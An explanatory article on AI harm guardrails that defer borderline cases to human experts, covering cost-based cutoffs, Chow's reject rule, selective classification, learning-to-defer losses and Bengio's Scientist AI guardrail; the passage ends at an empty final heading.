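# Deferring borderline AI harm judgments to human experts

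## What does it mean to hand a harm judgment to a person?

A guardrail is a component that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs, such as a user's request, the system's answer or an action it is about to take, and decides whether to allow them. The guardrails discussed here estimate a harm probability, which is how likely a given case is to lead to a serious harm that the designers have specified, such as a deliberate outbreak of disease. They allow cases with a low probability and block those with a high one. Borderline cases fall in between, where the guardrail can neither allow nor block with enough confidence, and an intuitive solution is to ask a human expert. Whether this makes an AI system safer against rare, catastrophic harms depends on the guardrail, the expert and how rarely dangerous cases appear.

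### One request, three outcomes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how laboratories test whether a respiratory virus has adapted to a new host. The user could be a student studying for an exam or someone planning an attack. The guardrail gives the request a harm probability of 0.3% (all numbers here are invented). A single cutoff at 1% would allow the request from either user, and one at 0.1% would block it from both. No cutoff can separate the two users, because they sent the same words and received the same score.

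With two cutoffs, the guardrail now allows everything below 0.1%, blocks everything above 5% and escalates whatever falls between, holding the request until a person has judged it. A virologist might see at once that any undergraduate textbook has the answer, and allow the request. Or they might read back through the conversation, find an earlier question that no student would need to ask, and refuse. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey of models that recognise their own limits, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out that human experts can use information that a model lacks, such as an additional medical test. Escalation is useful only if the reviewer has such extra knowledge, because a reviewer who sees the same sentence as the guardrail and knows nothing more is also guessing.

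Decision theory has formulas for where to set a cutoff based on how bad each kind of error is, but they require a reliable probability of harm, which is hard to get when the harm is rare. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain by collecting the days with that forecast and counting the wet ones. Checking a harm probability of one in a million takes far more cases. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* comparable cases pass without harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million comparable cases without harm, each followed long enough to establish that none resulted. Requests that the guardrail blocks don't count toward this total, because nobody finds out what those users would have done. Counting cases is also dangerous when the harm is catastrophic, because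 any one of them could be the catastrophe.

Better engineering can reduce the number of borderline cases, but it can't eliminate them for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard that runs on a computer can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide, for any output, whether it violates the policy. For policies without such an algorithm, blocking everything forbidden means also blocking infinitely many permissible outputs. The theorem applies only to perfect guards, and a company worried about virology questions would settle for much less than perfection.

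### The Scientist AI guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and scientific director of the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, has worked with several groups of co-authors on a guardrail that would need such a cutoff. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and estimates how likely things are but pursues no goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to check the outputs of other AI systems, including agents that act in the world. It would generate the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an output violates at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability is above a threshold. It is meant to stop misuses such as designing bioweapons. Bengio and his co-authors advise a stricter threshold where the estimate itself is uncertain. They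 also concede that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is very difficult to ascertain. This makes it difficult to set a threshold for one.

Bengio and colleagues mention people in a single sentence of their section on guardrails. After explaining that the guardrail should reject contradictory or wildly improbable queries, they add that it "can also escalate a query or defer to humans" in ambiguous or high-risk situations. They do not say who these humans would be, at what probability the guardrail would defer to them, or what knowledge they would have that the guardrail lacks.

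The mathematics of the cutoff came about six months earlier. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from the fact that nobody knows the true probability of harm, because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. Averaging the members' estimates goes wrong when the right member is in the minority, whereas acting on the most alarmed member's estimate never understates the danger. Their guardrail applies a tempered version of this. It keeps the theories τ that remain credible given the data, and it rejects an action *a* whenever

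$$\max_{\tau\ \text{credible}} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau) > C,$$

where *C* is the cutoff. They prove that, with a confidence the designer can choose, this maximum is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that the correct theory was among the candidates from the start.

Caution of this kind can reduce what an agent earns. In one experiment, an agent could pull the arms of a simulated ten-armed gambling machine up to 25 times, and the machine exploded if a reward came out too high. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that kept a wide set of theories rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. A guardrail with a narrow set rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Risk also accumulates, so a cutoff that seems tolerable for one action can be much too high for a series. An agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, would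 die in about 93% of games.

This earlier guardrail has only two outcomes. If it rejects every available action, the game ends and no person takes over. The closest it comes to a human role is a "mentor" who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy for overcaution and list among their open problems. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an earlier design of this kind, an idealised agent that avoids unprecedented events while at least matching its mentor's performance. Demonstrating harmless behaviour is a different job from ruling on a specific case, such as the virology question in the queue.

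The newest formal version is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Here the guardrail compares two futures, one in which the system releases its answer and one in which it withholds it, and looks at the difference in the log-odds of harm:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}} \geq \alpha.$$

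If the difference reaches the threshold α, the system returns "noprediction" instead of an answer. The difference in log-odds depends more on how many times the risk grows than on its absolute size. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand scores about 2.3, and so does an answer that raises it from 1% to about 9%. This is sensible for rare harms, but it requires the model to distinguish between two very small probabilities that, as noted above, almost no data can check. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset holds enough information for the model to recognise the relevant hazards.

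In this version, humans define the harm, because the authors regard defining it as a normative choice. After a refusal, however, the fallback is a conservative default action or policy, with no human reviewer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, states that the safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. A wrong call on the virology question would probably be one or the other. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that could attach to existing models, so somebody will have to decide what happens to its uncertain cases. The papers mention the possibility of an expert judging them but do not work it out, so this would be an addition to the design.

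### Counting the errors

A few rates describe how any such system performs. The invented counts below show what happens to 100,000 requests sent through a guardrail with three outcomes. The rows group the requests by their true status, as an all-knowing observer would record it.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98,886 | 100 | 994 | 99,980 |
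| Total | 98,888 | 112 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it allows, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it treats as harmful, here 100 of 99,980, or 0.1%. Human reviewers also have miss and false-alarm rates. Coverage is the share of cases the guardrail decides itself (99%), and the escalation rate is the share that goes to a person (1%). These two add up to 100% only because a person receives every case the guardrail leaves undecided.

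The share of harmful cases in the escalated column is thirty times the base rate, so the guardrail is useful for sorting. Even so, only six of the 1,000 requests a reviewer works through will be dangerous.

A guardrail is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the requests it gives a 2% probability of harm should turn out to be harmful. A guardrail that assigned 0.02% to every request in the table would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its scores would not help choose which thousand to escalate. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that hold back when their confidence is low, Rabanser (2025) argues more generally that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its cases.

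### Abstaining and deferring

A model that abstains gives no decision on a case, while one that defers passes the decision to a particular person. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat these as separate problems, partly for the practical reason that only deferring requires an expert. The designers must accept that expert as they are. The expert may be inconsistent and opaque, and can look at only a limited number of cases.

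Abstaining also requires that doing nothing be safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer carries its own risk. For example, silence could harm a laboratory worker who asks what to do after a suspected exposure to a virus.

Any claim that human review makes a system safer has to name the alternative, as the invented counts show. If the guardrail abstains on the 1,000 middle cases and all of them are refused, 2 harmful requests get through in total and 1,094 harmless ones are refused. If reviewers judge those 1,000 cases instead and wrongly approve 2 of the 6 harmful ones, 4 harmful requests get through, but most of the 994 harmless users in that group get an answer. Review is therefore more useful than blanket refusal but less safe. If the guardrail simply allowed the middle cases, 8 harmful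 requests would get through, so review would halve that number.

### Before the action or after it

A reviewer can judge a case while it is pending or after it is over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common positions. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Oversight from over the loop scales well, but the human notices individual harm late. Escalating borderline cases such as the virology question puts a human in the loop for those cases only.

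Review before the action can prevent the harm, but the user has to wait, and an AI agent partway through a long task has to stop. Review afterwards interrupts nobody and gives reviewers more evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message that looks harmless alone can look different within a long conversation or across several. At OpenAI, automated systems flag activity, and trained staff then assess it in context and can ban the user. But a ban doesn't take back a laboratory protocol that the user has already copied. For an irreversible harm, later review helps only if it catches an early step, or a repeat offender, before the user has everything needed to cause the harm.

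### Three conditions

Deferral can help only if the right cases reach the expert. In the table, the guardrail allowed two harmful requests outright, so no virologist will see them.

The expert must also judge the escalated cases better than the guardrail would have. General skill is not enough, because the escalated cases are those that were hard for the guardrail, and some may be hard for everybody. If a student and an attacker send identical words, a virologist can't tell them apart either without learning more about them.

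Finally, the expert needs the time to look and the independence to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for overseers who know they may override the machine, have trained on cases where it was wrong, can see its confidence and limits when they decide, and don't suffer in their careers when an override slows the work. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. Lawmakers have postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for one large group of high-risk systems. Until then, a company can nominally provide "human review" by giving a tired contractor an approve button, though *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* does not count such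 token steps as responsible oversight.

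## When should a model abstain instead of deciding?

The cutoffs in the virology example, 0.1% and 5%, were arbitrary. A designer can choose better ones by considering how bad each outcome would be. This is the oldest approach to the reject option, which lets a model abstain. It comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that reads handwritten forms might leave a smudged digit to a typist. C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for when to abstain in 1957, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) added a general relation between how often such a machine errs and how often it abstains.

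### From costs to cutoffs

In the simplest version of Chow's rule, as Rabanser sets it out, a correct answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and abstaining has a fixed penalty. The model should answer when its probability of being wrong is lower than the penalty for abstaining, and abstain otherwise. With only two possible answers, abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 1/2, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

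A guardrail's two possible mistakes are far from equally bad, so they need separate prices. Let *p* be the harm probability, *L* the loss from allowing a harmful case, *b* the cost of blocking a harmless one and *r* the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right, and that allowing a harmless case or blocking a harmful one costs nothing. The expected costs of the three choices are then

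$$\text{allow: } pL \qquad\quad \text{block: } (1-p)\,b \qquad\quad \text{review: } r.$$

Review is cheaper than allowing if *r* < *pL*, which means that *p* is above *r*/*L*. It is cheaper than blocking if *r* < (1 − *p*)*b*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *r*/*b*. The guardrail should therefore ask a person whenever

$$\frac{r}{L} < p < 1-\frac{r}{b}.$$

Suppose allowing a harmful request costs $10 million, blocking a harmless one costs $100 in lost business and goodwill, and a review costs $20, including the user's wait. The guardrail should allow requests with a harm probability below 2 in a million, block those above 80%, and send the rest to a reviewer. The virology question, at 0.3%, should go to a reviewer because allowing it has an expected cost of $30,000 and blocking it about $99.70, compared with $20 for the review.

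Even when a request is 79% likely to be harmful, it is worth paying $20 to consult a reviewer who never errs. The review adds no danger and avoids a 21% chance of wrongly refusing a customer.

Without a reviewer, the guardrail would have a single cutoff at the probability where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost, *p* = *b*/(*L* + *b*), or about 1 in 100,000 here. That cost is just under $100, which is the most a review can be worth. If reviews cost more than that, the abstention zone disappears and the guardrail should decide every case itself.

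The same calculation can be run backwards to find the costs that a company's cutoffs imply. If a review costs $20, a lower cutoff of 0.1% is right only if a harmful request does $20,000 of damage, and an upper cutoff of 5% is right only if wrongly refusing a user costs about $21. A deliberate outbreak would do far more than $20,000 of damage, so a company that uses these cutoffs for outbreaks has either set the cost of the harm far too low or not done the calculation.

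### When the loss is catastrophic

If *L* rises to $10 billion, which is still low for the cost of a pandemic, the lower end of the review zone drops to 2 in a billion. The upper end stays at 80% because it doesn't depend on *L*. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, showing that a type of request is safe enough to allow without review would take about 1.5 billion comparable requests without harm. Almost every request about biology would qualify for review, and so would a great many unrelated to biology. A service with a million requests a day could spend up to $20 million a day on review.

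It is harder than it sounds to keep the zone and review only its most important cases. The expected losses at different harm probabilities show why.

| Harm probability | Allow | Block | Review | Saved by reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $10 | $100 | $20 | nothing (allow) |
| 1 in 100 million | $100 | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| 1 in a million | $10,000 | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| 1% | $100 million | $99 | $20 | $79 |
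| 90% | $9 billion | $10 | $20 | nothing (block) |

With a loss from harm this large, a guardrail without a reviewer would block both a request with a 1% chance of being harmful and one with a 1-in-a-million chance. Blocking already prevents the harm, so review only avoids the loss from turning away a user who was probably harmless. Reviewing either request therefore reduces the expected loss by about the same amount, even though the first is ten thousand times as likely to be harmful. Adding an infallible reviewer makes the system more useful but no safer.

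Any company with customers would refuse to block requests on such a scale, and that changes the ranking. Requests that aren't reviewed are then allowed, so a review saves *pL* − *r*, and reviewers should start with the highest probabilities and work down. Which cases people should review therefore depends on what would happen to those cases without a review. But even this ranking gives reviewers no reason to stop before the probability falls to 2 in a billion. When the possible losses are catastrophic, comparing costs does not narrow the queue to a small set of borderline cases, so something else has to limit it.

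### Choosing a rate instead of a price

Many designers would rather not put a price on an outbreak at all. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications, and invite the reader to try setting them for a car that can disengage its own autopilot. They use selective prediction, which describes a model by two rates. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's decision on case *x*, *y* the correct answer and ℓ the loss from any difference between them. A selection function *g*(*x*) equals 1 if the model decides the case and 0 if it abstains. Writing E for the average over all cases,

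$$\text{coverage: } \phi = E[g(x)] \qquad\quad \text{selective risk: } R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

Selective risk is the average loss on the cases the model decides itself. In the previous section's table of 100,000 requests, the guardrail decided 99,000 and got 102 wrong (2 misses and 100 false alarms). If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, its selective risk was about 0.1% at 99% coverage.

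A model can usually lower its selective risk, the error rate on the cases it decides, by deciding fewer cases. A risk-coverage curve plots this risk when the model decides only the tenth of cases it is most confident about, then the most confident fifth, and so on. The curve rises from left to right if the model is right more often when it is more confident. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the curve is flat, and abstaining creates work for human experts without reducing the error rate.

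Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on such a curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network misclassified about 6.5% of the photographs when it had to classify all of them. They used roughly 5,000 labeled photographs to find the confidence cutoff that would keep the error rate below a chosen target with 99.9% certainty, then tested that cutoff on another 5,000.

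| Target error rate | Photographs decided | Errors among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |

Removing the last few mistakes requires the most abstention. Lowering the error rate from 6% to 4% reduced the network's coverage by fewer than five percentage points, while lowering it from 2% to 1% reduced coverage by six. On ImageNet, which is harder and has many more categories, the method guaranteed that the right label would be among the network's top five guesses 98% of the time, but only if the network abstained on about 40% of the pictures. These results are impressive for photographs, but guaranteeing two errors in a million with the same certainty would require at least 3.4 million labelled cases without a mistake.

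In these experiments Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed the risk and maximised coverage. A designer can also fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which is called bounded abstention. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends it when the limit is how fast someone can process the rejected cases, and credits Chow with solving this version too, in 1957. Bounded abstention suits a company that can pay for a fixed number of reviews a day. According to Ruggieri and Pugnana, designers usually set the cutoff by running the model on cases kept out of its training and taking a percentile of its confidence scores. For 99% coverage, the model abstains whenever its confidence is below the 1st percentile of those scores.

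In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that setting a price for abstaining, fixing the risk and fixing the coverage all lead to an optimal rule of the same form. The model abstains when the expected loss of its best available decision is above a cutoff, with a random draw for cases exactly on it. The three approaches differ only in where they set the cutoff. In the $10 billion example, the expected loss of the best decision peaks at a probability of 1 in 100 million, where allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of $100. A guardrail that followed this rule with a fixed review budget would send requests near that probability to reviewers first, and would block those at 1% without review.

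Choosing the loss ℓ also means pricing the errors again. Geifman and El-Yaniv count every mistake equally, which is reasonable for photographs but badly misleading for rare harms. A guardrail that allowed all 100,000 requests in the earlier table would make only 20 mistakes, an error rate of 0.02% at full coverage. By this measure, checking nothing is five times as good as using the guardrail that catches most of the harmful requests. With a price of $10 million per miss and $100 per false alarm, the guardrail does better, with a loss per decided request of about $202, compared with $2,000 without it. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on abstention with two classes, makes the general objection that even models with a fixed abstention rate require the costs of the two errors, or at least their ratio, which for an outbreak is the number designers hoped to do without.

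### The price of zero risk

If a single miss could be catastrophic, the natural target is no misses at all. A model can meet that target by abstaining on everything, so the question is how much it can decide without ever being wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied this for problems where some perfect rule exists. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the labelled examples and decides a case only if all the remaining rules give the same answer. If the perfect rule was among the candidates, it is also among the remaining rules, so any answer they all give must be correct.

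How often the surviving candidates agree depends on how many candidates there were at the start. With a finite list, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of undecided cases shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten times the data cuts it to about a tenth. With an infinite list, the guarantee can vanish. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases on which any learner that must never err has to reject everything. For other distributions, including mixtures of bell curves, they could guarantee that the learner decides a useful share of cases. They warn that, in general, aiming for very small risks may require a very high rejection rate.

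This is close to what happened in the gambling-machine experiment, where the guardrail by Bengio and colleagues rejected nearly every action when it kept a wide set of theories. Harm judgments are also harder in one respect. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the same input always has the same correct answer, but the correct answer differs when the student and the attacker ask the same question.

### Ambiguity and novelty

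A model has two broad reasons to abstain. One is ambiguity, as when different users send identical requests, and the other is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces ambiguity to two sources. Either the harmful and harmless cases overlap in all the information available to the model, or the model is of the wrong kind to represent the difference, as when a guardrail scores each message separately and the harm lies in the combination. More training data does not resolve either kind of ambiguity.

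Novel cases can come from situations missing from the training set, gradual change in the world, faults such as a broken sensor, or people who construct inputs to mislead the model. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that abstains on patients younger than those in its training data. Even a high confidence score for such a patient doesn't justify a decision, because the score isn't based on data from patients that young.

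The cutoffs from the cost calculation do not detect novelty. Suppose a user asks about a laboratory technique that researchers published last week. The guardrail may assign the request a harm probability of one in a billion because it resembled none of the harmful examples in the training data. That probability is below both cutoffs, so the guardrail would allow the request. Designers need a separate test. For instance, the guardrail could estimate how common similar requests were in the training data and abstain when the estimate falls below some minimum. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a test can filter requests before they reach the model, without using the model's output. Ambiguity rejection does use that output, so it works well only if the model's confidence score is reliable.

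Ambiguous and novel cases also need different reviewers. In an ambiguous case, the missing information is usually about the user or the context, so the reviewer needs access to the earlier conversation and the authority to ask what the answer is for, or to check that the user works at the laboratory they mention. For the new laboratory technique, the missing knowledge is about the subject, so full access to the user's account might not help. That case needs a specialist who understands the technique and who may need a few hours to read the literature. If the input is novel because it contains a string of odd characters designed to confuse the guardrail, a security engineer should review it.

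A specialist's ruling on a new technique can become a training example and spare the next reviewer the work. But ambiguous requests keep coming back to the queue, because a ruling that one user was a student is little help in judging the next person who sends the same words.

Reviewers can only be matched to cases in this way if the guardrail passes on why it abstained. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a different problem that abstains on predictions that are uncertain or look discriminatory. When a prediction looks discriminatory, the classifier gives the reviewer the pattern that raised the suspicion, such as a much higher rate of unfavourable predictions for one group than for others with the same education. They argue that this helps the reviewer judge whether the concern is justified. A guardrail's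 note could be much shorter. If it read "no similar request in training data", a dispatcher would know not to send the case to someone whose only advantage is access to the user's history.

### Probabilities, costs and a competent reviewer

Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct, and El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that he worked with distributions that were fully known. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows that, under this condition, one can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rates at different cutoffs, without checking any answers. For example, if a model accepts a thousand cases on which its probability of error is truly 1%, about ten of the answers will be wrong. This would be useful for rare harms, because almost nobody has enough confirmed cases to count the errors, but the calculation relies on the same tiny probabilities that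 the confirmed cases were supposed to check.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the probabilities are estimated, because the estimates contain errors. It reports a better trade-off on remote-sensing images when each class has its own cutoff. Selective prediction only needs confidence scores that rank the cases properly. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds even if the ranking is poor, though the model then decides fewer cases. The guarantee applies only to new cases drawn from the same source as the labelled ones.

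Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, trained a system to predict which of a forecasting model's forecasts would go badly wrong. It ranked the forecasts well on the data collection it had learned from and less well on a new one, though retraining on part of the new data recovered much of the loss. The researchers also caution that a forecast can look certain in the conditions where the model is systematically wrong. Experiments on guardrails are needed to test whether their harm probabilities fail in the same way.

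The costs are also hard to define when errors and rejections are measured in different units, as Franc and colleagues note, such as deaths in an epidemic and minutes of a reviewer's time. Because the lower cutoff is *r*/*L*, a thousandfold error in the estimated loss moves the cutoff by the same factor. Estimates of catastrophic losses can easily differ by that much.

The cost calculation also assumed that $20 buys a correct verdict. *Learning with Rejection* gives extra medical tests and the transfer of a caller to a customer representative as typical costs of abstaining, both of which involve someone competent taking over. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a car that hands control to its driver, who they hope is awake. Selective risk leaves out the rejected cases, so a guardrail can improve its score by passing every hard request to a person who gets them all wrong. A reviewer who sometimes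 approves a harmful request adds an expected loss to every review. That loss grows with *L*, so the rule for abstaining has to account for the expert's errors as well as the model's.

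## How does a system learn which cases an expert should take?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, as if the reviewer were equally good at all of them. A guardrail that follows it can therefore send a case to someone who is more likely than the guardrail to get it wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma-detection model that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A reject option would pass those tumours to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

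Their solution is learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule on the errors of both the model and the expert.

### The loss of the whole system

Unlike selective risk, the loss for learning to defer includes what happens after the model abstains. Let *e* be the expert's decision and *r* the fee for asking, with the other symbols as before (*g*(*x*) equals 1 if the model decides the case and 0 if it doesn't). The average loss of the model and expert together, in the form used by Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, is

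$$E\big[\,g(x)\,\ell(f(x),y) + (1-g(x))\,(\ell(e,y)+r)\,\big].$$

When the model decides, only its own error counts. When it defers, the expert's error and the fee count instead.

Deferring one case does not change the loss on any other, so the best rule simply takes the cheaper option each time. The model should defer whenever

$$E[\ell(e,y)\mid x] + r < E[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x],$$

which means that the expert's expected loss on this case, plus the fee, is below the model's. If the expert's expected loss is the same for every case, the left side is a constant and we are back to Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove the matching result for training: learning to reject is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss never varies.

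*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if every error counts equally and asking the expert carries no penalty, the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

Two cutoffs on the harm probability cannot always express such a rule. Suppose a question about viruses and one about nerve agents both score 0.3%, and the only reviewer on duty is a virologist. The best rule might escalate the virus question and block the nerve agent question. Madras and colleagues tried both adding two cutoffs to an existing model's score and using a neural network that also uses the case itself to decide whether to defer.

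### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The cost example in the previous section had a reviewer who never erred. Suppose instead that the expert misses a share *m* = 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share *a* = 5% of harmless ones. The other numbers stay the same (*L* = $10 million, *b* = $100 and *r* = $20). At a harm probability *p*, a review now has an expected cost of

$$r + p\,mL + (1-p)\,ab.$$

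The second term covers harmful requests that the expert approves, and the third covers harmless ones that the expert blocks. Allowing still costs *pL* and blocking (1 − *p*)*b*. Review is cheaper than allowing if

$$p > \frac{r+ab}{(1-m)L+ab} = \frac{25}{9{,}000{,}005} \approx 2.8 \text{ in a million},$$

and cheaper than blocking if

$$p < \frac{(1-a)b-r}{mL+(1-a)b} = \frac{75}{1{,}000{,}095} \approx 75 \text{ in a million}.$$

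With an infallible reviewer, the guardrail should send a request for review when its probability of being harmful is between 2 in a million and 80%. Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes lowers the upper limit to 0.0075%, and the guardrail should block anything riskier without review. The virology question, at 0.3%, is far above that limit. Reviewing it has an expected cost of about $3,025, of which $3,000 comes from the chance that the request is harmful and the expert approves it. Blocking it has an expected cost of $99.70.

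The upper end of the zone depends almost entirely on how often the expert misses.

| Expert's miss rate | Review is cheapest from | up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 in a million | 79% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 in a million | 0.74% |
| 1% | 2.5 in a million | 0.075% |
| 10% | 2.8 in a million | 0.0075% |
| 50% | 5 in a million | 0.0015% |

Blocking a request is certain to prevent the harm, but an expert who reviews it may wrongly allow it. When the harm is very expensive, even a small chance of a miss outweighs the $100 saved by serving a harmless user. The virology question would be worth reviewing only if the expert missed fewer than one harmful request in 400. Raising *L* to $10 billion lowers both ends of the zone a thousandfold, so an expert who misses 10% of harmful requests should see only requests with a probability of harm between 2.8 and 75 in a billion.

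The comparison is very different for a company that won't block so many customers. Allowing the virology question has an expected cost of $30,000, so having the same fallible expert review the question saves almost $27,000.

### A loss that a computer can train on

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Because deferral is all or nothing, a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions and leaves the system loss the same, though occasionally it flips a decision and the loss jumps. The system loss therefore usually provides no direction to follow, so researchers train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also yields the best rule for the original loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

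*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows how an inconsistent surrogate goes wrong. It studies systems that choose both an expert and the extra information to give that expert. In its example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert, without the information. One natural surrogate multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of information. It scores the experts at 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40, and picks the second because its score is lower. The 0.90 loss raises the first expert's score even though the best choice avoids that loss, and more data would not correct the error.

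Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferring with more than two categories, according to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022). They treat "defer" as one more answer that the network can give. The network divides a total of 1 among all the answers, with a share *s<sub>i</sub>* for each ordinary answer *i* and a share *s*<sub>defer</sub> for deferral. The loss on one training example is

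$$-\ln s_y - [e=y]\,\ln s_{\text{defer}},$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a larger share for the correct answer, and the second rewards a larger share for deferral whenever the expert was right. Let η<sub>i</sub> be the probability that answer *i* is correct and *q* the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is lowest at

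$$s_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1+q}, \qquad s_{\text{defer}} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so the largest one belongs to whichever is more likely to be correct, the model's best answer or the expert's. If the model's best answer is 90% likely to be correct and the expert's is 95% likely, the shares are 46% and 49%, and the system defers to the expert.

Dividing the deferral share by one minus that share gives an estimate of the expert's chance of being right. A partly trained network can produce a share of 60%, which would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) recount in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* that later researchers proposed a different surrogate to give calibrated probabilities. Calibration matters for a guardrail because the expected loss from deferring depends on how often the expert errs, not only on whether the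 expert is better than the model.

This loss also counts every error equally, which is a more serious problem for rare harms. With the fallible expert from the cost example, a system trained with this loss would send a request to review only when the probability of harm is between about 5% and 90%, so it would allow the virology question without review.

Mozannar and Sontag also give a version for unequal costs. It weights each option by how much cheaper it is than the worst option on the same example:

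$$-\sum_i (c_{\max}-c_i)\,\ln s_i.$$

For a harmless request that the expert would approve, allowing costs nothing, blocking costs $100 and review costs $20, so their weights are 100, 0 and 80. For a harmful request that the expert would catch, the weights are 0, 10,000,000 and 9,999,980. In the earlier table of 100,000 requests, the 20 harmful ones would carry over 95% of the total weight. The surrogate has its minimum in the right place, but the network would learn about deferral almost entirely from those 20 examples.

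Consistency also guarantees little when a network has only nearly minimised its surrogate. Montreuil and colleagues prove that if training ends a distance *u* above the surrogate's minimum, the resulting decisions have an average cost at most 2√(*C*<sub>0</sub>*u*) above the best possible, where *C*<sub>0</sub> is an upper limit on the cost of any case. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is about $10 million, guaranteeing an average cost within $20 of the best requires *u* to be below 0.00001, even though a single example can add millions to the surrogate. Real training may do much better than this worst case. But Montreuil's doctoral summary, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026), lists the gap as an open problem, since even consistent surrogates can give poor rules when the model cannot represent the best one.

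### Training together or separately

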